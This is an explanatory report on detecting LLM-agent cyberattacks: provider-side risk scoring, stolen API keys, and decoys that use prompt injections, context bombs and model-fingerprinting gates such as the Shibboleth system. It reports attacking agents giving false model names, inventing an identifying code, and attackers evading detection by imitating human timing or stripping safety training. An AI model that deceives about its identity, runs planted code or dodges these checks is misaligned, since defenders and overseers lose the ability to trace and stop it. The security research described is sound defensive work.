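Traditional risk formulas multiply their parts, so a zero in any part makes the total zero. Suppose an inexperienced user has no harmful intent but gets an agent to produce a working, self-spreading exploit. With invented scores of 0 for intent, 30 for the model's contribution and 25 for possible impact, multiplication gives 0 and addition gives 55. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that such a case would stay visible. They make the same argument about someone who has built malware but has no known victim.

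The choice makes sense for deciding which cases to examine first, but it means a high score isn't necessarily evidence of malice. An honest researcher who builds a dangerous exploit could score highly on two of the three parts, and a provider that banned accounts by score alone would treat the researcher much like an attacker.

The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation. GTG-1002, the espionage group whose harness divided its intrusions into small jobs, received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Technical skill correlated about as weakly (0.28) after the researchers removed the skill component from the score. Whether people used the chat interface, the programming interface or a coding agent also made no measurable difference.

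Lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one computer in a network to others, was the strongest marker of high risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Stealing passwords from a computer's memory or files was also more common among the riskiest accounts. Targeted phishing was about as common among the riskiest accounts as among the least risky, so a phishing request is a poor indicator of how dangerous the rest of an operation is.

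The result for lateral movement may be partly built into the score. The study describes lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest risk weight, and an intruder who is already moving through a network has also had some impact. An account would therefore score higher for using it, and the average would partly reflect the researchers' judgement of the technique. That judgement is reasonable, since the intruder has to be inside a network already, but the scores aren't independent evidence for it.

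The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also found that more people asked for help with activity inside networks they had already entered, which would be a real change in behaviour.

The study covers only banned accounts, so it gives no false positive rate for any of these markers. About 6.5% of the banned accounts used Claude for lateral movement. That is 65 times the rate among honest accounts if 0.1% of them do the same, but only 6.5 times if the honest share is 1% because many security testers use the model. A provider would need data on its honest customers to know which figure is closer. The sample also leaves out attackers whom Anthropic never caught, and their techniques may be different.

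### An account is not an actor

Guru and colleagues refer to the 832 accounts as 832 actors, which is convenient for counting. But an account records which customer's login or key came with a request, not who sent it.

The difference is clearest with an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows which customer to bill. Anybody who has the string can use it. In a case that Anthropic labels GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, obtained a victim company's AI keys from its software vendors. An attacker then used one of the keys under that company's name for about three weeks. He compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity service and continued an attack on a nonprofit organisation.

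If a thief used a customer's stolen key, the account's registration details and payment history would still be genuine. A monitor that summarised the account's history would mix the owner's work with the thief's, and a long record of honest use might make the account look safer. A sudden change in subject, working hours or network address could reveal the theft, but a customer's new project could cause the same change. If the provider finds a stolen key, it should cancel the key and warn the owner rather than ban the account, because a ban would punish the victim.

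Some customers also have agreements that stop the provider from retaining their data. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio excludes trusted organisations with such agreements. This sensibly protects a hospital or a law firm, but a stolen key from one of these customers would be particularly hard to detect with a monitor that depends on stored history.

Attackers also create multiple accounts. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes Russian-speaking malware developers who used temporary email addresses for one-off sessions and made small improvements to their malware in each. Clio found accounts that were reselling access to Claude, so requests under one account could come from many unrelated people. An app developer's key may also carry requests from thousands of users.

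A monitor that treats one attacker's accounts as separate people may never collect enough evidence to flag any of them, while one that treats unrelated people as a single user can flag an attack that never happened. Suppose one customer of a reseller has an agent read a payroll file, and a moment later another customer has an agent email a document to an outside address. A monitor that combined their activity would record a file being read and a document then being sent out, a sequence that often indicates data theft.

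Investigators try to link accounts through details that attackers fail to change. OpenAI (2025) describes a cluster of accounts whose activity matched that of known phishing groups. At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which is strong evidence because few people share an email address. In another case from its February report, OpenAI noted that supposed employees of a Hong Kong company wrote in the simplified characters of mainland China, worked mainland business hours and used VPNs, which hide a user's location. Each of these details fits millions of people, so they support a link only when combined with more specific evidence.

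Similar content can also suggest a link between identities, but students on the same security course may send similar requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that when an attacker's identities can't be linked at all, no defence tested both stopped misuse and kept false blocks within set limits.

### Identity checks and verified access

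A provider could make accounts easier to link by checking the identity of everyone who opens one. An honest customer would normally go through the check once, while an attacker who wanted 40 accounts would need 40 convincing identities. This would make it more expensive to spread an attack over many accounts and give investigators a better starting point when they found such an attack.

Stronger identity checks would mostly burden honest people. They would have to give identity documents to a company that may also hold their private conversations, and a breach could expose both. People without suitable documents would lose access, and so might journalists or dissidents who have good reasons not to give their names. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger checks reduce access and privacy. The checks would also not have stopped the use of the stolen key, because its owner was a real company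 that could have passed them.

It seems more proportionate to ask customers to prove that they are security testers only when they want help with risky work, not when they just want help with an email. Anthropic now directs higher-risk requests that could serve either attackers or defenders through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals keep using its models for defensive work.

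Verifying users could let a provider refuse risky requests while blocking fewer honest people. Suppose 1,000 accounts ask an agent to move through a network, and 20 of them belong to attackers. The provider verifies 900 of the 980 honest users, but two attackers also pass, perhaps with stolen accounts. The unverified group then contains 18 attackers and 80 honest users, so 18% of it is malicious, compared with 2% of the original group. If the provider refuses only the unverified accounts, it wrongly blocks 80 people instead of the 980 it would block by refusing everyone.

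Those 80 people could include students, volunteers who maintain open-source software and testers at small firms without the right paperwork. The two attackers in the verified group would face less suspicion than before when using the model, so the provider would still have to monitor that group. These figures are invented, and Guru and colleagues don't report how many people apply to Anthropic's programme or how often it makes mistakes.

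Verifying that a user works as a security tester doesn't establish that the owner of a particular network has given permission to attack it. The provider could ask for evidence of each contract, but this would delay testers and give the provider more confidential documents to protect. If the requirements become too burdensome, some honest testers may move to models that they can run themselves, which attackers can also use without a provider monitoring them.

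## Decoys and timing tests on the attacked system

A model provider can read an agent's instructions, but Dorota's employer has only the records of its own machines. It can make those records more informative by adding things that no employee needs, such as a decoy server or the password to an account nobody uses. Anyone who tries to use them is worth investigating. To learn whether the intruder is an LLM agent, the firm also has to put something in the decoy that people, scripts and language models respond to differently.

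### Palisade Research's decoy server

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes a honeypot that Palisade Research ran on the public internet for about three months. The honeypot imitated a server that accepts SSH connections, a standard way to log in to a remote computer and type commands.

Palisade started with Cowrie, an open-source honeypot, and changed its default users and replies, which can give a decoy away. *SoK: Honeypots & LLMs*, by Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, cites a study that found more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet by searching for 20 telltale default responses. To attract attackers, Palisade gave the decoy 10 internet addresses in various countries and domain names that suggested government defence work. It also had the decoy listed in Shodan and Censys, two search engines that hackers use to find machines.

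An intruder who connected received the usual welcome text, followed by a message addressed to an LLM with instructions to run a made-up command, "cat8193", before continuing its task. Similar text appeared in some files and in the output of common commands. In one version, the command needed a key, the name of the first US president.

An ordinary attack script sends its commands without interpreting such text, so it wouldn't work out the key. An LLM agent's harness passes the output of each command to the model, which may follow the instruction and type the command with "Washington". The server would then display a request for a poem about the intruder's original purpose and goals, to try to get the agent to reveal its instructions.

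Reworr and Volkov chose this order after testing different injections on an agent that used GPT-4o. Presenting the extra task as an important step to complete first worked better than telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions. Injections requesting the agent's own instructions succeeded less often, so the honeypot sent them only after the agent had complied with a harmless request.

A curious person could also type "Washington". The researchers therefore measured response times, and found that their GPT-4o agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read the text and type an answer. Most of the scripted attacks on the honeypot were also faster than 1.7 seconds, so only the two tests together could single out an agent:

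| Intruder | Follows the hidden instruction | Replies within 1.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Script | No | Usually |
| Person | Possibly | No |
| LLM agent | If the injection works | Usually, in the GPT-4o tests |

In one session that Reworr and Volkov describe, the intruder followed the hidden instruction with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, although it never revealed its own instructions. In another, the intruder also followed the hidden instruction but often took more than 10 seconds between commands. The researchers thought this intruder was probably a person who happened to comply, but they couldn't rule out a slow agent.

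### Eight suspects in eight million attempts

The honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 suspected agents, or about one suspect per million attempts. The base rate is so low that a detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of attempts would produce almost nothing but false alarms, about 8,100 of them:

8,130,731 × 0.001 ≈ 8,100

Even if all 8 suspects were agents and the detector caught every one, only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about one in a million.

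The timing test couldn't come close to that by itself, because it would flag most of the scripts. The hidden instruction did nearly all the filtering, since a script has almost no chance of entering the right command and naming the right president by accident. But an agent that ignored the instruction would have been recorded as another attempt, so 8 is a poor estimate of how many agents attacked the server. Reworr and Volkov also caution that their decoys covered only a small part of the internet, and that attackers targeting better-protected systems may work differently.

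Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* project continued after the paper. Its dashboard, with data into December 2025, lists 16,629,593 attempts and 14 suspected agents, three of which passed both tests. The 14 detections came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

The second half of the data therefore added only six suspects in about 8.5 million attempts, even though the GTG-1002 intrusions took place in 2025. Attackers with agents may rarely have bothered with poorly protected SSH servers, or newer agents may have ignored the hidden instruction. The dashboard's counts fit both explanations.

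A defender can reduce the work of reviewing alarms by grouping them by source. The busiest address on the dashboard made 156,368 attempts. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% might raise about 156 false alarms for that address, and a reviewer could dismiss them together.

### Response times of newer models

The 1.7-second threshold is now mainly of historical interest because it came from agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that replies without reasoning at length. Many newer models reason before they act.

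*Honeyval* (2026), a framework for testing honeypots that use an LLM to write their replies, shows how slow newer models can be. Even the fastest Gemini Flash models took more than 3 seconds to reply, and GPT 5.4 Nano, a small model, had a median of 4.3 seconds. These models were running the decoy, not attacking it, so their times are only a rough guide to an attacker's speed. But Palisade's timing test would misclassify an attacking agent that took 4.3 seconds per step as a person.

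Raising the threshold to 5 seconds would identify such an agent, but it would also flag some people who type quickly or paste in prepared commands. The right threshold would also keep changing, because a model's speed depends on its hardware and on how long it reasons about each step. An agent can also write and run a script, so that its commands arrive at the speed of a script. Or the attacker can add pauses to imitate a person, although this slows attacks on thousands of machines.

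The pattern of pauses may be more useful than the length of any single pause. A summary on daily.dev of a later honeypot study describes an attacker that sent requests in bursts with a "sawtooth" rhythm, picked up fake passwords from comments in a web page's code, and changed its strategy partway through the session. An agent could produce this rhythm by sending a batch of requests and then pausing while the model interprets the results. A person who runs a script, reads the output and runs another could also produce it, so the timing is only supporting evidence. Using a password that appeared only in a comment is more informative, because the attacker had to recognise it as a password.

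### Planted text that makes an agent stop

Defenders can also use prompt injection to interrupt an attack. Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes a test in which Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, put a short text inside a decoy secret. The text, which Tracebit calls a context bomb, is meant to trigger the attacking model's safety training so that it refuses to continue. Schneier's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) gives as examples a request for instructions on making inhalable anthrax and, for Chinese models, a reference to the "Tank Man" of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

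Tracebit had agents running on five models explore an imitation of a company's Amazon cloud system, which contained ten possible attack paths. Over 152 runs, the agents completed at least one path in 91% of runs without a context bomb and 15% of runs with one. The agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 gained full administrator access in 93% of runs without a bomb and in none with one. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, but it was also the least successful at gaining administrator access without a bomb.

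The runs without a context bomb had no decoys, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the decoy from the effect of the text inside it. Some agents might have wasted time on a plain decoy too, and runs with one would have tested this. However, a fall from 93% to zero is probably too large for a plain decoy to explain.

Every run with a context bomb raised an alert, including those in which the agent went on to succeed. An agent triggers the alert by touching the decoy, regardless of how it responds to the text inside, so a plain decoy could have detected it just as well. The text matters because it can stop an agent that might otherwise finish its work before anyone responds to the alert.

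Schneier points out that this technique works only against models with guardrails, and expects more attackers to run models without them on their own machines. Help Net Security reports that Tracebit hadn't yet tested models stripped of their safety training. An attacker who noticed his agents kept stopping could switch to such a model or try to filter out the text.

Security specialists disagree about how long prompt injection will remain useful to defenders. Pasquini and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist injected instructions, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that the weakness may never be fully fixable, because LLMs don't inherently separate data from instructions. Resistance could improve without becoming complete. In that case, an injection that works on one agent in ten could still provide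 occasional detections, but it would be much less useful for stopping attacks, and a count of agents based on it would be far too low.

### Decoys that exploit how agents search

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, USENIX Security 2025) sets out six strategies and 15 techniques for defending against malicious LLM agents. Only one technique requires prompt injection, and most of the others rely on false information that seems useful to an intruder.

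| Strategy | Example | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mislead the agent's perception | A false log entry saying that all known flaws have been fixed | Stop or delay |
| Divert its attention | Log entries that lead to unimportant machines | Stop or delay |
| Offer specialised lures | A password that a person and a model copy differently | Detect |
| Corrupt its reasoning | Three files, each of which sends the reader to the next in a loop | Stop or delay |
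| Manipulate its role | Text that triggers the model's safety training | Stop |
| Make it run code | A script that claims to disable security software but raises an alarm | Detect, stop or delay |

Only four of the 15 techniques are meant to detect an agent. One is a lure too obvious for most skilled people to follow, such as a link with "thisIsATrap" in its address, but the models often followed it. Another uses characters that software displays differently from how a model reads them. For example, a web address might end in "page_for" on a person's screen, while a model reads "page_for_LLM" because the last four characters are invisible. A request for the longer address is evidence that a model read it.

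The researchers tried the same idea with a password on four models. A person copied it from a text editor, and the models read it as part of a login task. With some special characters, every model's result differed from the person's, but other characters were less reliable. The test didn't include ordinary scripts. A script that copied the raw contents of the file might also include the invisible characters, so the defender might mistake it for a model.

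Agents also tended to follow one lead to its end before trying another. In 20 trials, an agent consistently followed a chain of 250 nested folders, starting with "private_docs", to the deepest level. The researchers used this to delay the agent, but a defender could also set an alert on a deep folder that a person would probably never reach.

In the most realistic test, an agent called PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, attacked each of 11 practice machines three times with planted decoys and three times without. It failed in every run with decoys, which the paper reports as a 100% success rate for the defence. But the agent never broke into four of the machines without decoys either, so only the other seven provide evidence that the decoys prevented a break-in. The test did not measure whether anyone could detect the agent.

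Each decoy was less reliable alone. The techniques' average success rate was between 55% and 68%, depending on the model. The paper argues that an agent that encounters enough decoys will eventually fall for one.

Ten decoys that each worked 14% of the time would have about a 78% chance (1 − 0.86¹⁰) of catching an agent at least once, if they worked independently. They may not be independent, because an agent that recognises one fake log entry may also recognise nine similar ones. In that case, the other nine would add much less than this calculation implies.

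Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defences. When the researchers described the defences in the attacking agent's instructions, the decoys worked only about 1% of the time, but the agent also rejected 94% of the genuine information it found. A combination of several countermeasures reduced the decoys' success rate to 14%, while the agent rejected 25% of the genuine information. Attackers face false positives too, because real passwords that were left carelessly look much like planted ones. These results are for GPT-4o, and current models may be better at telling real information from decoys.

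Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes a newer kind of decoy that talks to the agent. Thinkst, which sells decoys, built a web service that offers to help visiting agents reach their goals and asks them questions in return, such as which systems they plan to attack next. The company reports that the decoy fooled agents in 100% of its internal tests, across a range of models. It published that result before describing the test network, so outsiders can't yet judge how hard the test was.

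Answering such questions requires understanding language, as following Palisade's hidden instruction did, but the agent can answer without abandoning its task. The answers may be false. When the decoy asked one agent for an identifying code from its SSH software, the agent invented one. The defender could still conclude that something had answered, but searching other systems for the invented code would not help an investigator.

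### Planted credentials

An ordinary honeypot, without invisible characters or a conversational server, is enough for a defender who only wants to know that an intruder is present. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, who are researchers at AI Sweden and the vehicle maker Volvo rather than decoy vendors, explain that an organisation's logs contain so much harmless activity that finding an intruder in them is slow and requires detailed knowledge of the network. They add that a honeypot's log is much easier to search because honest users have no reason to use the honeypot.

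*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) goes further, claiming that any interaction with a honeypot is hostile by definition because the honeypot has no legitimate use. This is true of a decoy that nobody could reach by accident, but few decoys are that isolated. Employees browse shared folders, backup programs copy them, and an authorised assistant agent might open every file in them, including any decoys.

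Planted credentials reduce this problem because the intruder has to find them and try to use them. Suppose Dorota's employer plants an email in her mailbox with the subject "IBAN changes" and a login for a fake supplier portal. The attacker's agent searches for "IBAN", finds the email and tries the login. The portal exists only to raise an alarm, so the firm learns that somebody has read her mail.

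Dorota could come across the message herself, so opening it would be weak evidence of an attack. Trying the password would be much stronger evidence. Suppose half of all intruders try the password, but only one harmless session in 100,000 does. The likelihood ratio is then 50,000, which would raise the odds of an attack from 1:100,000 to 1:2. If half of all intruders opened the message, but one harmless session in 1,000 did too, the ratio would be 500 and the odds would rise only to 1:200. These numbers are invented, but they show why an alarm on the password would waste much less of an investigator's time.

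The planted login would also help when the mailbox records are incomplete, for instance because search logging was off or the intruder read a downloaded copy offline. The firm would still get an alarm when the agent tried the login.

Decoy credentials are easy to create. Zeltser, a security practitioner, describes how to do it with Canarytokens, a service that offers decoy web addresses, documents and keys for Amazon's cloud. The defender picks a type, gives an email address for alerts and puts the file or key where an attacker might look. Depending on the type, an alert can include the time, the source internet address and its approximate location, and the user agent. In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, Zeltser adds that decoy credentials can reveal an intruder who got in through a flaw the organisation hasn't fixed. They work regardless of how the attacker entered, which is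 useful if AI helps attackers find new flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

Nick Biasini of the security company Cisco Talos suggested an even simpler decoy in IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* A firm could direct traffic for its unused internal addresses to one place. Any scan of those addresses would probably warrant an investigation. The decoy doesn't depend on an agent reading or believing anything, because an agent that scanned the firm's whole network for targets would reach those addresses anyway.

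Decoys are inexpensive, but most organisations still treat them as optional. Zeltser has not seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require them, and organisations have more basic security work to do. Decoys also need some upkeep. A decoy login for a supplier portal looks less convincing after the firm changes suppliers, and a new employee who doesn't know it is a decoy may try it.

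The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has tested decoys more widely in a series of trials. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and 'cyber deception' tactics* reports that the results were positive, but that the agency warned decoys could create a false sense of security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, the agency plans to have at least 5,000 decoys on the UK internet, 20,000 inside organisations' networks and 200,000 in cloud systems, along with two million honeytokens (planted items such as false credentials). About 90% of organisations preferred not to advertise their use of decoys, but there is evidence that attackers become less confident when they know a company has them, so organisations that keep quiet may lose some of the benefit.

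### What an alarm leaves unknown

A firm that gets an alarm from a planted password knows that the password was used, but not whether a person, a script or an LLM agent used it. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports research by the security company Horizon3 in which 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time and human hackers 37%. This makes decoys promising for catching agents, but much less useful for telling them from people.

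An agent is only about 2.1 times as likely as a person to take the bait (78.5 ÷ 37). If one intruder in five were an agent and the rest were people, taking the bait would raise the chance that an intruder was an agent from 20% to about 35%. For most purposes this uncertainty doesn't matter, since the firm has to block the stolen account either way. But a researcher counting agents would need an additional test such as Palisade's, and Pasquini and colleagues designed more elaborate decoys for investigators who want to know which model is attacking.

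The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety. If half of all intruders try the planted password, a session where nobody tries it is still about half as likely to be malicious as before. The agent in Dorota's mailbox could copy the genuine bank details, ignore the supplier portal and leave without raising an alarm. Some agents can also recognise decoys, and those in *Honeyval*'s tests repeatedly cited slow replies as a clue.

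A decoy deep inside the network may reveal the intruder only after he has copied data along the way. The firm would then need its other records to find out what he took.

### Detecting an attacker and striking back

All the detection methods so far can work on the defender's own machines. Some of the same researchers also got agents to run the defender's code on the attacker's machine. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planted a message that presented a command as an urgent security fix, and all three hacking tools they tested downloaded and ran the code. Thinkst reports that its talking decoy got an agent to run code as part of a fake registration step. The code opened a reverse shell, a connection through which the defender can send commands to the attacker's machine.

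That access could reveal who the attacker is, but using it differs legally from recording what an intruder does on one's own server. Pasquini and colleagues warn that running code on the attacker's machine "can be considered a form of hack-back", which means breaking into the attacker's systems in return, and conclude that such methods aren't generally applicable. The law varies between countries, but being attacked doesn't automatically allow an organisation to enter someone else's computer.

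The computer may not belong to the attacker. Attackers often work through rented servers or hijacked machines, so a firm that struck back might damage another victim's files or destroy evidence that the police need. The agent could also belong to a security tester whom another department had hired. Striking back by mistake could make the firm itself an intruder, which is more serious than the time an investigator loses to a false alarm.

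Context bombs and false log entries are less clear-cut because they are meant to change how somebody else's software behaves, even though they stay on the defender's machines and run no code elsewhere. A firm that wants to avoid this uncertainty can plant a password, wait for someone to use it, and then close the stolen account and disconnect the affected machines, all within its own network.

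## Identifying the model and software behind an attack

A planted password reveals that somebody is using a stolen mailbox, but not which model or harness the intruder is running. In one case, an attacker's agent exposed this information by mistake when it started a file server in its operator's home directory, which put the whole workspace on the open internet. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the settings of the operator's AI tools there, along with target lists and logs of the agent's sessions.

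### What the exposed files revealed

The logs showed that the model was DeepSeek and the harness was Hermes Agent, an open-source program that the operator controlled through Telegram. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that his team could read the instructions the attacker had passed to the models.

In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent looked for servers with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found one, but the attack failed because the server lacked a necessary setting. The agent then compared ten other product families, chose the automation tool n8n, and found three servers running vulnerable versions. This attempt also failed, because the servers' web forms required a login. The operator had more success working manually, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems.

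The files contained settings for three more harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Qwen Code. Qwen Code could use models from several Chinese companies. The operator had barely used Claude Code or Qwen Code. Unit 42 couldn't establish how much Codex had contributed, because its chat logs were missing.

Most attackers don't publish their logs, so Dorota's employer would have to infer the model and harness from sign-in and mailbox records alone. Identifying them could help the firm connect break-ins and test its defences against the right software. For example, Hermes Agent hides part of secrets in certain formats before the model reads them. If the firm planted a decoy login in one of those formats, an agent running in Hermes could only try a shortened version, and an alarm set to react to the complete secret wouldn't go off.

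### Why ordinary fingerprinting methods don't work

Someone who can send questions to a model can often identify it from the answers. LLMmap, an earlier system by some of the researchers behind Shibboleth, sends eight chosen questions to an application and compares the replies with those of known models. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) presents a method for identifying the model behind a coding agent. The method gives the agent tasks and observes how it checks its work, recovers from failures, and handles a specification that conflicts with the tests.

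A firm under attack can do neither, since the agent takes its instructions from the attacker. Pasquini and colleagues call the firm's position "blind and passive" because it sees only the effects of the agent's actions and can't question the agent or change the environment during the attack. But the firm can decide in advance what an intruder will find. Their system, Shibboleth, published in November 2026, consists of decoy services that hand over something valuable only after the agent supplies information that helps identify it. The name comes from a biblical story in which soldiers recognised their enemies by how they pronounced the word "shibboleth".

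### How much one input can reveal

Pasquini and colleagues call each point where an agent has to supply something a gate. A gate might be a login, which requires a user name and password, or a form with a box for free text. Its discriminative power, δ, is the average difference between what two configurations enter, where a configuration is a particular model in a particular harness:

δ(g) = E[TV(g(c), g(c′))], for c ≠ c′

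Here g(c) is the probability distribution of the inputs that configuration c gives to gate g, and E is the average over all pairs of different configurations. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two distributions:

TV = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|)

It is 0 if two configurations give each input equally often and 1 if their inputs never overlap. Suppose there are only two models, A and B, in the same harness, and the firm has two gates. One is a login and the other requires a log entry about planned maintenance. The percentages are invented.

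| Gate | Input | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | User name "root" | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Login | User name "admin" | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Login | User name "test" | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Log entry | Begins with the time of the work | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| Log entry | Begins with the name of the site | 10% | 70% | 60 points |
| Log entry | Begins some other way | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

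The differences add up to 20 points for the login and 140 for the log entry. δ is half of each sum, so it is 0.1 for the login and 0.7 for the log entry. If both models are equally common, a defender who always picks the more likely one will be right (1 + δ) ÷ 2 of the time. That is 55% with the login, barely better than chance, and 85% with the log entry.

Fifteen models make 105 pairs, and a high average can hide a few pairs that the gate hardly separates. The true distributions are unknown, so Pasquini and colleagues estimate how well a gate works by having agents attack it. Claude Opus 5 designs a decoy and criticises its realism. Several agents then attack it, and another agent tries to sort the records by model without being told which model produced each one. The system then prompts each attacking agent to report whether it suspected a honeypot and why it behaved as it did, and a further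 agent uses the answers to revise the decoy.

### Getting an agent to name its model

One of the decoys is a server that uses MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting AI software to outside tools. The server offers access keys and database passwords for a group of substations. To open a session, an agent must enter the name of the model it runs on. This requirement looks plausible because MCP has an optional feature that lets a server use the visitor's model, and the decoy makes that feature compulsory. The decoy rejects empty, badly formatted and obviously fake names. Its error messages describe the required format but never include an example, because agents would copy it.

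Agents often gave false names without being told to. Across three decoys that required a name, 95% of attacks included at least one name, and 32% included at least one false name. About half of the false entries were placeholders, and about a third were the names of older models. On the MCP decoy, 13 of the 15 models tested identified themselves at least once as a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that such names are common in training data, or that some models were trained on the output of others.

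From the names an agent gives, they take the first one that has the right format, belongs to an LLM and isn't on a list of names that agents often borrow. In one attack, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the names of six older models, which the decoy refused, before giving its own. This rule identified the right model in 89% of attacks, while taking the first name given would have done so in 76%. But if an attacker really used one of the older models on the list, the decoy would reject the true name and encourage the agent to invent another.

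A defender could also use prompt injection to ask for the name, as earlier honeypots did to expose agents. Pasquini and colleagues compared the two approaches using five models. The compulsory field produced the true name in 14 of 15 attacks, while the injections produced it in none of 30. In the 21 injection attacks whose reasoning the researchers analysed, every agent recognised the injection, and 12 called the machine a honeypot or trap because of it. The experiment used a standard injection text from a public benchmark, so a better one might have obtained some names. The compulsory field still has the advantage of containing no instruction for a model to recognise.

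### Recognising a model by its writing

Once the session is open, the MCP decoy releases the keys only after the agent writes a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. Each must have at least 80 characters, and the agent can't submit the same text twice. In one session, an agent running on Kimi K3 claimed to be an old Google model, so its writing was the only useful evidence of its identity.

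The classifier breaks the text into overlapping fragments of two to five characters within each word. The word "log", for instance, contains "lo", "og" and "log". It weights the fragments with TF-IDF, the measure that email filters use for words, and averages the results for all the agent's texts to get a fingerprint, f. For every known model m, it stores a template, Tₘ, which is the average fingerprint from a few simulated attacks. It then picks the model with the highest value of

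cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ)

where μ is the average of all the stored fingerprints and cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Subtracting μ reduces the influence of fragments that every model uses because of the task, such as those in "rollback".

This is stylometry, which worked poorly on phishing emails because a detector trained on one collection often failed on another. A decoy has an advantage over a mail filter because its owner sets the writing task. Every model writes about the same subject in the same setting, so the remaining differences are more likely to come from the model. Pasquini and colleagues also tried more complex classifiers, which did no better on models in their training data and worse on new ones.

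### Recognising the harness

A harness has much less influence on what an agent writes. It does decide how to run commands and what to show the model, and a separate decoy tests for those habits. This decoy imitates a system for updating a company's computers. A log on it contains three secrets, any of which gives access to more data. Four popular harnesses show them to the model differently:

| Secret in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
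|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Complete | Shortened | Complete | Complete |
| Two-part access token | Shortened | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Three-part access token | Shortened | Shortened | Complete | Complete |

Hermes Agent and OpenClaw both shorten the three-part token, so an agent that logs in with the complete token can't be using either harness. If an agent tries a shortened token, the abbreviation helps identify the harness, because Hermes Agent marks the gap with three full stops and OpenClaw with a single ellipsis character. Every harness leaves at least one secret intact, so the agent can always continue.

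The second test measures how a harness handles a slow response. The decoy delays its answer to one request for 150 seconds without warning. Some harnesses stop a command that takes too long, and others let the model do something else while it runs. The time at which the connection closes, and whether other requests arrive before then, can distinguish these harnesses.

The third test uses a step where the agent must check several computers. A model often issues four checks at once. Some harnesses run them together, so the requests overlap at the decoy, and others run them one at a time.

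Each result leaves a set of possible harnesses, and the defender keeps those that fit all the results. Pasquini and colleagues worked out the sets in advance from the source code of about 20 harnesses. Some results are only suggestive because the model, rather than the harness, could have caused them. For example, if the model issues only one check at a time, a harness that can run several at once will look as if it can't.

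### Results and test conditions

The researchers tested 15 models, mostly popular ones that would carry out the attacks. Many of the most capable commercial models refused. The researchers tested Claude Opus 5 through Anthropic's programme for security professionals and ran it in the Claude Code harness. The other models ran in the Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode harnesses. Each agent attacked a decoy on a private network with one of seven goals, such as collecting passwords, copying data or getting in unnoticed. The researchers repeated the main tests six times for each pairing of model and harness.

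To check whether the method works in unfamiliar conditions, they also built the writing templates without one goal or one harness, then tested on attacks that used the omitted one. The second decoy in this table imitates a help desk that uses A2A, a standard for communication between agents.

| Decoy and test | Declared names only | Writing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, familiar goals and harnesses | 88% | 45% | 91% |
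| MCP, unfamiliar goal | 88% | 36% | 91% |
| MCP, unfamiliar harness | 88% | 41% | 90% |
| A2A, familiar goals and harnesses | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| A2A, unfamiliar goal | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| A2A, unfamiliar harness | 90% | 51% | 92% |

Random guessing among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time, so even the writing classifier is far better than chance. But most of the 90 to 92% accuracy comes from agents that gave their own names. The system uses the writing only when it has no valid name, and this adds just two or three percentage points. A third decoy, which imitates an SSH server and collects no prose, identified 84% of the models from declared names.

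In a smaller test where the agents were told to give a false name, the accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%, while the writing classifier's accuracy fell only from 81% to 77%. Pasquini and colleagues suggest ignoring any declared name for which they have no writing template, which raised the combined accuracy from 8% to 79%. However, all three false names in the test belonged to models without templates. An attacker who named a model with a template would get past this check. A defender could guard against that by requiring the name and the writing to agree, but this would leave more attacks unidentified.

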